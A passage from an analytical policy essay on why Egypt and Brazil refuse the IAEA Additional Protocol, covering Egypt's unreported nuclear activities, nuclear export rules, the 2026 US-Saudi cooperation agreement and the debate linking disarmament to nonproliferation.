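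In 2004 IAEA staff noticed that current and former employees of Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority had published accounts of nuclear work that Egypt had never reported. The agency raised the matter with Egypt that September and inspected several sites. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Egyptian director general, sent the Board his findings on 14 February 2005 in report GOV/2005/9. Most of the details are in *IAEA*, the Arms Control Association's article on that report, and in the figures from *The IAEA Reports on Egypt* by Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department.

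| What Egypt had failed to report | Amount and date |
|---|---|
| Imported uranium tetrafluoride | 67 kg, missing from its first declaration in 1982 |
| Uranium metal, some imported and some made in Egypt | 3 kg in total |
| Imported thorium compounds | About 9.5 kg, missing from the 1982 declaration |
| Irradiation of natural uranium in its two research reactors | Small amounts, in 16 experiments between 1990 and 2003 |
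| Earlier experiments of a similar kind | Before 1982 and from 1982 to 1988; Egypt could not find the records |
| Imported fuel rods with uranium enriched to 10 per cent, some of them used in dissolving experiments | Before 1982 |
| Tests at a pilot plant for separating plutonium and uranium from used fuel | 1987; Egypt never completed the plant |
| A decision to build a plant for extracting radioisotopes | It should have told the IAEA in 1997 |

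Some of this work resembled the early steps in making material for a bomb. Before uranium is enriched, chemists convert it to uranium tetrafluoride and then to uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use. Egypt made small amounts of the tetrafluoride but apparently no hexafluoride, and it had no enrichment plant. Producing plutonium involves irradiating uranium in a reactor, dissolving it in acid and separating the plutonium chemically. Egypt irradiated and dissolved small samples but did not extract any plutonium. The same techniques yield radioisotopes for medicine.

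The quantities were very small. If the 67 kilograms of tetrafluoride was ordinary natural uranium, it contained about 51 kilograms of uranium, of which only about 360 grams was uranium-235. The IAEA's significant quantity, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, is roughly seventy times as much. Egypt had explored a weapons option in the 1960s without getting far, but ElBaradei found no sign of a weapons programme in 2004. He called the reporting failures "a matter of concern" and said Egypt had cooperated. The Board did not find Egypt in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement.

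Egypt first answered in a press statement of 25 January 2005, which the IAEA later circulated at Egypt's request in *Communication dated 1 February 2005 from the Permanent Mission* (2005). Egypt blamed "differing interpretations" of its safeguards obligations and said all its activities were peaceful. That explanation is hard to apply to 67 kilograms of an imported uranium compound, which is the kind of material a first declaration is meant to list, though it might cover a few borderline experiments.

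Egypt gave the IAEA a more believable explanation in private. In 2004 its Atomic Energy Authority told the agency that it lacked the legal power to control all nuclear material and activities in the country. A presidential decree strengthened the authority's powers in 2006, according to Al Arabiya's *IAEA finds high-enriched uranium traces in Egypt*. The authority then searched the whole country and found more unreported items, including depleted uranium. The Nuclear Security Summit's *National Progress Report* on Egypt describes a 2010 law that set up an independent nuclear regulator whose duties include safeguards.

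The IAEA closed the original case in its safeguards report for 2008, which the Board considered in June 2009. It judged Egypt's statements consistent with its own findings and wrote that the issues were "no longer outstanding". Goldschmidt objected that the agency had not published an explanation of how it resolved them. He also thought it should have told the Board two years earlier about the further undeclared material. He mainly criticized the IAEA, and saw no grounds for concluding that Egypt had deliberately evaded its obligations.

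### The uranium particles at Inshas

The same report also disclosed that laboratories had found particles of both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium in swipe samples that inspectors took in 2007 and 2008 at Inshas, the research centre near Cairo where Egypt's two reactors stand. Egypt had never declared any enrichment. It suggested that the particles had entered the country on contaminated radioisotope transport containers. TradeArabia's *Enriched uranium traces found in Egypt* quotes the IAEA as saying that it had no indications to the contrary but had not identified the source.

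The Nuclear Threat Initiative's chronology quotes Mohamed El-Qollali, the head of Egypt's atomic energy agency, as saying in May 2009 that the IAEA had accepted the explanation. But the IAEA said in its report that it would keep trying to clarify the matter.

In late 2010 the IAEA was still investigating enriched uranium particles found in Egypt. *IAEA probes enriched uranium found in Egypt, says report*, an Associated Press story carried by Egypt Independent, described what officials said was a confidential Egyptian document. The document expressed fear of comparison with Iran and Syria, and raised the question of whether Egypt had made a mistake in not reporting the activity and in giving "unsatisfactory answers". Egypt's ambassador to the IAEA doubted that the document was genuine, while a senior diplomat thought it was. The diplomat also found the particles worrying because they could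 point to past undeclared experiments. The Associated Press thought the agency would probably close the case if the particles proved to be decades old and to have arrived on containers. Neither Egypt nor the IAEA appears to have announced how the inquiry ended.

Contamination is a plausible explanation. Producers of medical isotopes have commonly used highly enriched uranium, and a swipe sample can pick up a single speck. Some of the particles that alarmed inspectors in Iran in 2003 had also arrived on imported equipment, although it was for centrifuges rather than isotope production. The particles at Inshas justify questions but prove very little about what Egypt did.

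### Whether the existing safeguards are enough

Egypt's dealings with the IAEA since 2004 bear on its claim that comprehensive safeguards are the proper standard. Its 1982 agreement already required it to declare nearly everything in the 2005 report. A defender of the present system can therefore argue that Egypt needed to follow its existing rules, and that the IAEA uncovered the failures without an Additional Protocol.

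But the IAEA took more than twenty years to discover the unreported experiments, even though Egypt carried out 16 of them in reactors that inspectors regularly visited. The agency found them by reading what Egyptian scientists had published, and it might have taken much longer if the scientists had been more discreet. In 2026, Egypt asked the IAEA not to rely on information beyond what the law provides. On a strict reading, that request could discourage the agency from using such open sources.

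The IAEA's yearly safeguards conclusion was little help because it did not cover anything undeclared, which was where all of Egypt's problems lay. For 2008, the IAEA concluded that all declared nuclear material in Egypt had remained in peaceful activities, but its report for that year also described undeclared material and unexplained particles. Goldschmidt called the conclusion "correct but misleading".

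The protocol would have helped by requiring Egypt to describe every building at Inshas, including the unfinished separation plant, and to report fuel-cycle research that used no nuclear material. Inspectors could also have asked to visit places away from the reactors, such as laboratories that received the suspect isotope containers, and taken samples there.

The Additional Protocol would not have solved everything, because Egypt's nuclear authority could hardly have declared material it did not know about. But preparing a declaration can bring undeclared material and activities to light. Goldschmidt notes that South Korea admitted undeclared nuclear experiments in 2004 as it prepared to adopt its protocol. Egypt made a similar search only after the IAEA confronted it.

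These findings may also have given Egypt a reason to refuse that its diplomats do not mention. When Ramzy spoke in December 2007, the IAEA had not yet closed its inquiry into the old experiments, and inspectors were finding new particles. Giving inspectors more access could have led to more embarrassing findings. Fear of embarrassment can't be the original reason, because Egypt had already gone seven years without signing when the inquiry began, but it could have made the government more determined to refuse.

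Egypt's past failures do not weaken its complaint about Israel, which has far more to declare and declares almost none of it. But they cast doubt on the suggestion that Egypt's present inspections already give other countries the assurance the protocol would. Goldschmidt advised Egypt to apply the protocol's measures even if it would not sign. Egypt did not do so, although this would have let it answer the questions about Inshas without accepting a new legal duty while Israel had none.

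## Attempts to make the protocol a condition of nuclear trade

Brazil and Egypt both buy nuclear goods abroad, so exporters could press them to accept the Additional Protocol by making it a condition of sale. The United States led efforts to impose this condition for about twenty years. In July 2026, however, it signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia, which has no Additional Protocol, without requiring it to accept one.

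### The proposal of February 2004

On 11 February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that, from the following year, only states that had signed the protocol be allowed to import equipment for civilian nuclear programmes. A week earlier the Pakistani centrifuge expert Abdul Qadeer Khan had confessed on television to passing nuclear technology to other countries. Bush also asked exporters to stop selling equipment for enrichment, or for reprocessing (separating plutonium from used reactor fuel), to any country that did not already run a full-scale plant. Brazil had not signed a protocol and had not yet started its enrichment plant at Resende, so both bans would have applied to it.

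Signing a protocol was a poor test of good behaviour. Iran had signed one two months earlier, so Bush's condition, as worded, would have stopped sales to Brazil but not to Iran. Other American policies would still have blocked sales to Iran. The United States had signed its own protocol in 1998 but did not bring it into force until 2009.

The United States could not enforce the condition alone, because a country that did not meet it could buy from another supplier. It needed the agreement of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member states coordinate their rules for exporting nuclear goods. The Group decides by consensus, and its members included Brazil and Argentina, neither of which had a protocol. Adopting the condition therefore required the consent of two governments it would have penalised. Leaders of the G8 industrial countries backed the idea in June 2004 and hoped to add it to the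 Group's guidelines by the end of 2005, but the Group never adopted it for reactors or fuel.

The pressure caused resentment. In May 2004, the Arms Control Association reported, Ambassador Abdenur said Brazil was still studying the protocol and complained that it was "very unpleasant" to face pressure "as if we have evil intentions".

*Brazil, Argentina, and the Politics of Global Nonproliferation and Nuclear Safeguards* (Kassenova, 2016) traces the two countries' sensitivity about access to technology to the 1970s and 1980s, when the United States pressed suppliers to limit nuclear cooperation with other countries. Kassenova thinks Brazil and Argentina worry that rich countries will restrict this access in pursuit of non-proliferation goals. The protocol itself does not restrict technology, but making it a condition of trade would, and so would confirm that worry.

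### The 2011 rule and its regional alternative

In June 2011 the Group agreed on a much narrower rule that covers only enrichment and reprocessing. The guidelines had previously only urged restraint in these two areas. *New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade* (Hibbs, 2011) called the rule a compromise between states eager to stop sensitive know-how from spreading and states that feared discrimination by the few countries doing nearly all the world's commercial fuel processing.

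Under the text, which the Arms Control Association (2026) quotes, suppliers should approve such sales only if the buyer has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force or, "pending this", already applies "appropriate safeguards agreements in cooperation with the IAEA". These agreements include "a regional accounting and control arrangement for nuclear materials" which the IAEA's Board has approved.

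That describes ABACC, the agency through which Brazil and Argentina inspect each other. The European Union also has a regional system, but its members have protocols and don't need the alternative. According to Kassenova, Brazil and Argentina insisted that the Group recognise their arrangement as sufficient. Their position was strong because either country could have blocked the whole rule.

The members have disagreed about the agreement's meaning ever since. Brazil's foreign ministry announced that the Group had recognised ABACC's safeguards as "an alternative criterion to the Additional Protocol". Piet de Klerk, the Group's chairman at the time, maintained that the protocol was "the norm" for such exports. Three specialists whom Kassenova quotes read "pending this" as expressing hope that both countries would eventually sign the protocol, or at least adopt its key elements.

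The specialists have the better reading, because "pending" makes little sense unless a protocol is supposed to follow. The rule therefore endorses the protocol in principle, but it sets no deadline and no penalty for waiting, so Brazil can remain eligible for decades without signing, as it wanted.

Egypt does not belong to the Group, so it had no vote to bargain with, and it has no regional inspection arrangement. The obvious way to create one would be as part of the Middle East zone that Egypt has sought since 1974, but that zone needs Israel's participation. The 2011 rule therefore comes close to requiring the protocol of Egypt, but only if Egypt wants to import enrichment or reprocessing technology. It is buying Russian reactors with Russian fuel and has not had to test the rule.

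The rule is also less unfair to Egypt than it might appear, because it excludes all countries outside the NPT. Egypt could become eligible for this one class of goods by signing a protocol, while Israel would have to join the treaty.

### India's exemption

In 2008 the Group had already made a much larger exception, for India. Since 1992 its members had agreed not to sell reactors or fuel to countries outside the five nuclear-weapon states unless those countries accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material. India could not meet that condition because it had built nuclear weapons outside the NPT. In September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the members exempted it. (Governments had founded the Group in response to India's first nuclear test, in 1974.)

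India promised in return to separate its civilian and military facilities, continue its moratorium on nuclear testing and accept an Additional Protocol. According to Kassenova, that protocol contains little. India reports its nuclear exports but not its imports, uranium production or fuel-cycle research, and it does not allow complementary access. Many of its facilities remain outside any IAEA inspection.

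India's case is probably the best evidence that exporters treat states unequally. India never joined the NPT and tested nuclear weapons, yet it gained access to foreign reactors and fuel with a far weaker protocol than the one other governments ask Egypt to sign. India's supporters relied heavily on its responsible record as an exporter. Egypt attacked this kind of argument in 2026 when it rejected a division between "responsible" and "irresponsible" nuclear states. India's supporters could also point to a real gain, since India put more of its civilian reactors under inspection than before. But a state that refuses the protocol can fairly ask why exporters accepted partial inspection in India and would not accept full inspection of declared material in Egypt.

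Egypt had no say in the exemption. Brazil is less well placed to complain, because it was a member of the Group in 2008 and could have blocked it, but went along with the consensus.

The 2011 rule barred countries outside the NPT, including India, from receiving the Group's enrichment and reprocessing technology. This took back part of what India had gained, though reactors and fuel were unaffected. *Nuclear Suppliers Tighten Trade Rules* (2011), a Reuters story carried by the Carnegie Endowment, suggested that India might resent the change.

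### The US-Saudi agreement of July 2026

American companies can sell reactors only to countries that have a cooperation agreement with the United States, known as a 123 agreement after Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act. The Act does not require the buyer to have an Additional Protocol. The US agreements with Brazil and Argentina, concluded soon after the IAEA approved the model protocol, do not require one either.

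Congress tried to change this in a defence law for 2020, which bars the president from sending Congress the assessment that must accompany a 123 agreement unless the partner has implemented a protocol. According to the Arms Control Association, the president can waive the requirement by reporting that the agreement would serve American security and not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons.

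President Donald Trump used the waiver for Saudi Arabia in November 2025. Talks between the two countries had stalled for more than a decade, largely because Saudi Arabia would neither accept the protocol nor give up enrichment and reprocessing. Just Security attributes the Saudi refusal to concern about sovereignty and to a mistaken belief that the protocol would let inspectors go anywhere in the country. The Trump administration dropped both demands. The US energy secretary signed the nuclear cooperation agreement on 20 July 2026, and his Saudi counterpart signed it on 22 July (Davenport 2026, *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*).

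The agreement would run for 30 years. It commits the two governments to a two-year study of enrichment, after which they could agree to let Saudi Arabia host a plant. The plant would at first enrich uranium to no more than 5 per cent, and to as much as 20 per cent after a further study. The United States has never supplied enrichment technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state.

Instead of the protocol, the two governments signed a bilateral safeguards agreement that the IAEA would carry out. It borrows some of the protocol's language but covers much less. The comparison below relies on the Arms Control Association's reading of the published text; two side letters remain classified.

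| | Additional Protocol | US-Saudi bilateral safeguards agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | The whole country | Sites where the two countries cooperate |
| Notice before a visit | 24 hours, or two if inspectors are already on site | The same |
| Undeclared places | The IAEA can request access, at first for environmental samples | No assured access; the two governments consult the IAEA if a question stays open |
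| Centrifuge research without uranium | The state declares it if the government is involved; the IAEA can visit to resolve questions | No access |
| Uranium mines and mills | Declarations and visits | Apparently not covered if Saudi Arabia runs them alone |
| Environmental samples | At specific places, and across a region if the Board approves | At specific places only |
| General plans for the fuel cycle | Ten years ahead | Ten years ahead |

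The basic Saudi safeguards agreement would still cover all the country's nuclear material. Inspectors would mainly lack the powers that help them find something a government has hidden. A centrifuge workshop outside the joint sites, for example, would be as hard for them to reach as one was in Iran in 2003.

The Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) focuses on these gaps. They matter more in Saudi Arabia than in many countries, because its crown prince said in 2018 that the kingdom would build a bomb as soon as possible if Iran did. The association has found no evidence of illicit Saudi nuclear work. It also notes that Trump told the IAEA's General Conference in 2020 that "all countries should adopt the Additional Protocol".

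Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has been much more positive about the planned US-Saudi nuclear deal. In September 2026 he called the protocol the "ideal setup" but expected the IAEA's powers over conversion, enrichment and reprocessing in Saudi Arabia to be "very, very similar" to those in a protocol, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA set to win more investigative powers into Saudi Arabia's nuclear program*. On 18 November he went further and called the deal's inspection terms "very satisfactory" (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*).

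Grossi and the Arms Control Association are partly judging different things. His September remarks were about sensitive work that Saudi Arabia declares, where the bilateral agreement gives inspectors more than they have now. The association is worried about work that Saudi Arabia might not declare. The terms leave most of that problem unsolved, so "very satisfactory" is a generous description. Without a protocol in force, the IAEA still could not draw the broader conclusion for Saudi Arabia.

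Supplying an enrichment plant would also conflict with the 2011 rule, which the United States had pushed for. Saudi Arabia has neither a protocol nor a regional accounting system. A lawyer might argue that the bilateral agreement is one of the "appropriate safeguards agreements", the phrase that Brazil and Argentina secured for ABACC, but the United States is not in the region and would not be inspecting alongside the Saudis. The administration's unclassified assessment does not address the conflict. The rule isn't legally binding, so other members can do little except object or make exceptions of their own. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, predicts in CISAC's *Scott Sagan quoted for the New York Times* that other exporters will have an incentive to "cut deals with their friends as well".

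The main argument for the agreement is that Saudi Arabia would otherwise turn to Russia or China, perhaps with weaker inspections. That concern is reasonable for reactors but less persuasive for enrichment, because neither country has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, and Russia prefers to sell fuel for the life of a reactor. The commercial gains are also uncertain. Supporters of the Indian exemption promised reactor sales too, but no American company has sold India a reactor since 2008.

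Congress had not blocked the agreement by early December 2026. The administration submitted it on 24 August, and it takes effect after 90 days of continuous session unless Congress passes a law to stop it. *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal* (Zengerle, 2026) reports that House Democrats introduced a resolution of disapproval in September. Two Democratic senators did the same in October. The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026) reports that the senators expected a vote within days, but that the resolution was unlikely to pass both chambers, which Republicans control until January. AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, expected the agreement to come into force later in December (*Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). The next Congress will have Democratic majorities and could still add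 restrictions.

The day after the announcement, Trump wrote that the deal was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel. The text of the agreement contains no such condition. Still, his statement suggests that Washington was willing to demand politically difficult concessions from a nuclear customer, and that it cared more about recognition of Israel than about inspectors' access.

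The agreement with Saudi Arabia makes it harder to press Brazil and Egypt to accept the protocol. Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy notes that the United States had been among the strongest proponents of requiring states to accept all of the protocol's provisions instead of choosing among them. In 2004, Brazil's ambassador asked for recognition that one model did not suit every country, and American officials disagreed. In 2026, they negotiated a tailored arrangement for Saudi Arabia, which has a far shorter record of inspection than Brazil.

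### Argentina's next agreement with the United States

The next US nuclear cooperation agreement with Argentina will show whether Washington still wants other countries to adopt the protocol. The current 123 agreement expires in 2027, and the two governments are negotiating a replacement. The Argentine Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement following the 19th Meeting of the U.S.-Argentina Joint Standing Committee* (2026), issued on 6 March, commits them to finishing the text quickly. It supports effective IAEA safeguards in general terms but does not mention the protocol, so what the new agreement will say about the protocol is not publicly known.

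Under the 2020 law, either Argentina can implement a protocol or Trump can send Congress another waiver report. A waiver for Argentina would be easier to defend than one for Saudi Arabia, because Brazilian and IAEA inspectors have been checking Argentina's declared material for more than thirty years.

Argentina may have its own reasons to sign. Its nuclear industry exports more than Brazil's, and Kassenova argues that a protocol could bring Argentina political benefits and greater confidence abroad. Advisers to President Mauricio Macri favoured signing when he took office in late 2015. Grupo Convergencia, a group of Argentine academics and specialists, responded that signing without Brazil would end the two countries' shared system. Macri's government did not sign.

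If Argentina signed now, no inspector would gain entry to a single Brazilian building. Brazil's position would still become more difficult:

- It would be the only member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group never to have signed a protocol.
- It could no longer present the refusal as the shared policy of two neighbours, and its closest nuclear partner would have accepted that a protocol can be added to mutual inspection.
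- Argentina would have to tell the IAEA about exports of specially designed nuclear equipment to Brazil, much as France already does under its own protocol.
- Brazil could still use the regional alternative in the 2011 rule, but other suppliers would have a stronger case that "pending this" had meant something.

The loss of the shared position would probably matter most. If Argentina concluded that it should offer the world more than ABACC provides, Brazil would have to explain why it should not do the same. Grupo Convergencia's fear that the system would collapse seems exaggerated, because a protocol adds to existing inspections rather than replacing them. Kassenova even suggests that ABACC could take on checking for undeclared material in both countries. Still, if Argentina signed without Brazil's agreement, it could damage the political trust that makes the joint inspections work, and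 it has good reason to prefer signing together with Brazil.

A new agreement without a protocol would have the opposite effect. Brazil's 123 agreement runs until 2029, and its negotiators could ask for the same terms Argentina had obtained.

### What refusal has cost

Egypt's nuclear power station at El Dabaa, on the Mediterranean coast, is a good test of whether refusing the protocol has hurt the country's nuclear trade. In 2007 Egypt was planning its first power reactors and objected to suppliers who might demand the protocol, so a trade condition was most likely to affect it at El Dabaa.

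Egypt's comprehensive safeguards agreement was enough for Russia and South Korea to supply its nuclear power project without the protocol. Egypt and Russia agreed on four large reactors in 2015, and builders began pouring concrete for the first in 2022. Russia is lending Egypt up to $25 billion, about 85 per cent of the expected cost, and will supply fuel throughout the reactors' lives. South Korea, an American ally with a protocol of its own, is building the turbine halls.

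Refusing the protocol might have delayed Egypt's reactors or left it with worse terms. The United Arab Emirates accepted a protocol and gave up enrichment. It bought four South Korean reactors in 2009 and had all of them running by 2024, while Egypt's are still under construction. But the Emirates could pay for their reactors much more easily, and Egypt went through a revolution in 2011 and years of financial trouble. Egypt now depends on Russia for its reactors, its fuel and most of the money. More bidders might have reduced that dependence, though few could have matched Russia's loan even if Egypt had signed the protocol.

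Russia also built the power reactors in Belarus and Iran, and neither country has a protocol in force. Other countries are willing to sell too. According to the Arms Control Association, Saudi Arabia sought bids for its first two reactors from French and South Korean companies as well as Russian and Chinese ones. An exporter that demands the protocol will usually lose the sale if its competitors do not demand it.

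Brazil is a weaker test, because it ordered both of its working reactors, one American and one German, in the 1970s. Work on a third has stopped and restarted since the 1980s, mainly because of money problems and, more recently, a corruption investigation. The Resende plant cannot yet meet all of Brazil's enrichment needs, and European and Russian companies have supplied the rest. France is helping with the non-nuclear parts of the submarine. No one has sold Brazil a naval reactor, but a protocol would probably not have changed that, because the countries that build them share the technology with very few allies.

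Some exporters do make the protocol a condition of sale. Australia, which has the world's largest known uranium resources, decided in 2005 to sell uranium to non-nuclear-weapon states only if they had a protocol. The policy has little effect on Brazil, which mines its own uranium, or Egypt, which will get its fuel from Russia.

Refusing the protocol may have greater disadvantages outside trade. Without a protocol, neither country can receive the IAEA's broader conclusion. A protocol would probably also have made it easier to settle Brazil's submarine safeguards and the questions about the particles at Inshas. Both governments evidently find these disadvantages acceptable.

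Most countries with nuclear facilities accepted the protocol although no general trade rule required it. APLN's *Nuclear Safeguards Must Be Strengthened, Not Compromised*, from a network of Asia-Pacific policy experts, counts 55 that accepted it among the 65 non-nuclear-weapon states with nuclear facilities. Exporters were left trying to persuade a handful of holdouts, but some supplier would sell those governments the goods they most wanted even if they didn't accept the protocol.

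## Would disarmament have changed the answer?

Brazil says it refuses the Additional Protocol because the nuclear-weapon states have not disarmed, and Egypt says it refuses because Israel remains outside the NPT. If these are the real reasons, disarmament should end Brazil's refusal, and Israel's accession to the NPT should end Egypt's. If the two governments would have refused anyway for other reasons, neither event would make much difference. Nobody can test this directly, but many other governments make the same complaint about disarmament, and most of them have accepted the protocol.

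### Three states that complained and signed

Much of the pressure for disarmament comes from the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries that took neither side in the Cold War. BASIC's *Keeping the Non in the Non Nuclear Weapons States* (2018) counts 116 of its members in the NPT and calls it the most vocal group of non-nuclear-weapon states. *The Unspectacular Future of the IAEA Additional Protocol* (Hibbs, 2012) reports that 75 members had concluded protocols by April 2012. So roughly two-thirds of the movement's governments joined in pressing for disarmament and still accepted the protocol.

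South Africa and Indonesia belong to the movement. Mexico is only an observer, but it campaigned for disarmament with South Africa, Brazil and Egypt in the New Agenda Coalition. The protocol dates below come from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *IAEA Membership, Safeguards Agreements, and Additional Protocols*.

| | Protocol signed | In force | Nuclear activities | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
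| Indonesia | 29 September 1999 | Same day | Three research reactors | No nuclear-armed neighbour |
| South Africa | 13 September 2002 | Same day | Two power reactors, a research reactor, no enrichment since the 1990s | No nuclear-armed neighbour; dismantled its own six bombs |
| Mexico | 29 March 2004 | 4 March 2011 | Two power reactors | Borders the United States, its main trading partner |
| Brazil | Never | | Two power reactors, enrichment, a submarine programme | No nuclear-armed neighbour |
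| Egypt | Never | | Two research reactors, four power reactors under construction | Borders Israel |

None of the three countries signed when disarmament was going well. Indonesia signed two weeks before the US Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty. South Africa signed three months after the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences, and Mexico signed while the Bush administration was studying new types of nuclear weapon. Mexico had signed seven years before its protocol took effect, so its signature wasn't a response to the US and Russian cuts under New START, which took effect a month before the protocol did.

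Their positions on the protocol also differ. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2023(4) Cooperation with the IAEA* (2023) lists Indonesia and Mexico, but not South Africa, among the governments that consider the protocol "an integral part" of IAEA safeguards. South Africa had also joined Brazil and Argentina in objecting to the draft supplier rules on enrichment technology, according to an August 2010 Carnegie Endowment article. It seems to regard the protocol as its own choice and is reluctant to see suppliers demand it of others. Mexico accepted the protocol even though, as Hibbs notes, it had complained in international meetings about extra safeguards burdens.

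Hibbs quotes John Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, as saying that states accept the protocol to gain assurance about their neighbours' nuclear programmes and to show that their own hide nothing. The second motive fits South Africa especially well. In 1993 it revealed that it had built and dismantled six bombs, and it gave IAEA inspectors unusually free access to check. By 2002 inspectors had already been able to look for most of what a protocol could expose.

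South Africa has not accepted every new duty. It still holds weapons-grade uranium from its old weapons programme and has refused American requests to give it up. Its government evidently judges each proposed duty by the burden it would impose, and the protocol imposed little.

Anger about disarmament may still matter despite these three cases, because none of these states had centrifuges to shield or a nuclear-armed neighbour outside the NPT. A government might refuse only when it has both the complaint and one of those conditions.

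Six non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT had enrichment plants at the start of 2025, and they offer a partial check. Germany, the Netherlands and Japan have protocols in force, and Brazil, Argentina and Iran do not. The United States has promised to defend the first three, if necessary with nuclear weapons, but not the other three. The states it protects have less reason to resent its arsenal and more reason to cooperate with it. Six cases are too few to separate the effect of the alliance from the effect of weaker resentment.

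### What officials told Choubey

For the Carnegie Endowment report *Are New Nuclear Bargains Attainable?*, Choubey (2008) asked foreign ministry officials from sixteen non-nuclear-weapon states why their governments resist new duties. The states included American allies inside and outside NATO, leading developing countries and members of the Non-Aligned Movement.

US policymakers had hoped to trade disarmament steps, such as ratifying the test ban, for other states' support on non-proliferation, such as accepting tougher inspections. The officials rejected this as unfair because the nuclear-weapon states had already promised those steps and could not ask for more in return. According to the Carnegie Endowment's account of a November 2008 discussion of the report, Choubey concluded that the nuclear-weapon states would have to fulfil earlier commitments before others would *consider* additional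 obligations.

In that discussion, Achilles Zaluar, a Brazilian diplomat, was more specific than Brazil's official texts. He said the nuclear-weapon states must carry out the thirteen disarmament steps agreed in 2000, and the United States must ratify the test ban treaty. A French diplomat objected to the word "bargain", arguing that disarmament serves the nuclear-weapon states' own security and is therefore not a concession to anyone.

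Choubey's interviews are good evidence that many governments share the complaint, since American allies made it as well as critics. They are much weaker evidence of the complaint's effects. A diplomat whose government had refused the protocol to protect a military secret would probably still cite fairness to a visiting researcher. The interviews also covered sixteen foreign ministries, not the defence ministries and navies that sometimes have more influence over the decision.

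If the officials meant what they said, though, the finding suggests that disarmament alone would not win over the holdouts. Keeping the old promises in full would not earn a new concession in return. It would only restore the conditions under which Brazil or Egypt might consider the protocol on its merits.

### Research on the link

Scholars call the idea that disarmament helps non-proliferation the linkage hypothesis. *Towards a Stronger Non-proliferation Regime?* (Demarest, 2012) summarises the critics' argument that few states acquired nuclear weapons during the Cold War, when the superpowers' arsenals were huge, and that proliferation worsened afterwards as the arsenals shrank. On this view, governments seek the bomb because of threats nearby, and cuts to the American arsenal make no difference to them. Some critics also fear that deep cuts would make allies such as Japan doubt American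 protection and want weapons of their own.

The critics' argument is mostly about which countries build nuclear weapons, whereas Brazil and Egypt are deciding whether to accept more inspection. Demarest quotes a reply by former US senator Sam Nunn that fits their case better. Nunn expected disarmament to make many other nations more willing to help stop Iran and North Korea, though he did not expect it to inspire those two countries.

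Knopf's *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (*International Security*, winter 2012–13) is the fullest assessment of both sides. Knopf weighed the arguments that disarmament affects other states' decisions against their counterarguments, in five groups: security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology. He concluded that signs of commitment to disarmament tend to increase support for non-proliferation, but that too many other things influence governments for disarmament to solve the problem alone.

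*Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, Knopf's summary of the article for the Belfer Center, describes fairness as the most powerful link between disarmament and nonproliferation and gives the Additional Protocol as an example. People who feel cheated often react emotionally and refuse to cooperate, even when cooperating would benefit them. In a standard laboratory game that shows this, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Many people reject a small share although it is better than nothing. A government might likewise reject the protocol even though it would be safer if every country adopted it.

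Knopf also argues that non-nuclear-weapon states pay less attention to warhead totals than to policies that show whether the nuclear-weapon states intend to keep their weapons indefinitely. He recommends completing the thirteen steps and thinks American ratification of the test ban would be an especially strong signal. But he expects a renewed commitment to disarmament to have a modest effect.

Knopf reasons carefully, but one step is weak. He argues that because the claim of "no linkage" will not hold in every case, some degree of linkage probably exists. Exceptions to an opponent's argument make the link plausible, but only evidence from actual decisions could show how often disarmament has changed one. Knopf compares arguments and does not measure how governments responded to particular cuts. Governments also differ from players in laboratory experiments, since ministries can deliberate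 for years and have lawyers who can restrain angry officials.

Grotto's *Why Do States That Oppose Nuclear Proliferation Resist New Nonproliferation Obligations?* (2010) addresses almost exactly the question that Brazil and Egypt raise. He thought the usual answer, that slow disarmament puts other states off, is mainly an argument about symbolism. Some governments resist new duties because of what accepting them would seem to endorse, and not necessarily because they fear attack by a nuclear-weapon state. After comparing this explanation with alternatives, Grotto concluded that some disarmament may be necessary to win certain countries' support, but he did not think it would be enough where a new duty also raised unresolved security or economic concerns. His article is also a theoretical argument, but its conclusion fits Brazil well, because the navy would have the same concerns after any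 amount of disarmament.

The dates when states adopted the protocol offer a rough test. *The IAEA Additional Protocol after the 2010 NPT Review*, which Hibbs wrote in early 2012, lists 94 protocols in force in December 2009 and 115 in February 2012. The IAEA counted 144 in June 2025.

| Period | Protocols entering into force | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| May 1997 to December 2009 | 94 | 7 to 8 |
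| December 2009 to February 2012 | 21 | 9 to 10 |
| February 2012 to June 2025 | 29 | About 2 |

Adoption was slightly faster around the time of New START and slowed as relations between the United States and Russia got worse, which fits the linkage hypothesis. But adoption also slowed because fewer states remained to sign. Hibbs adds that most of the states that joined after 2010 had little nuclear activity and that the IAEA was running seminars to help such states, some of which had never opposed the protocol but merely knew little about it. The first row is the most informative because it shows that 94 states adopted the protocol during twelve years that most disarmament campaigners considered a disappointment.

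### Brazil after the cuts of 2010

In April 2010 the United States published a Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of what its nuclear weapons are for, and signed New START with Russia two days later. The review reduced the role of nuclear weapons, promised not to use them against non-nuclear-weapon states that keep their NPT obligations, and committed the administration to seek ratification of the test ban treaty. If Brazil's refusal depended on disarmament, there should then have been some sign that Brazil was reconsidering.

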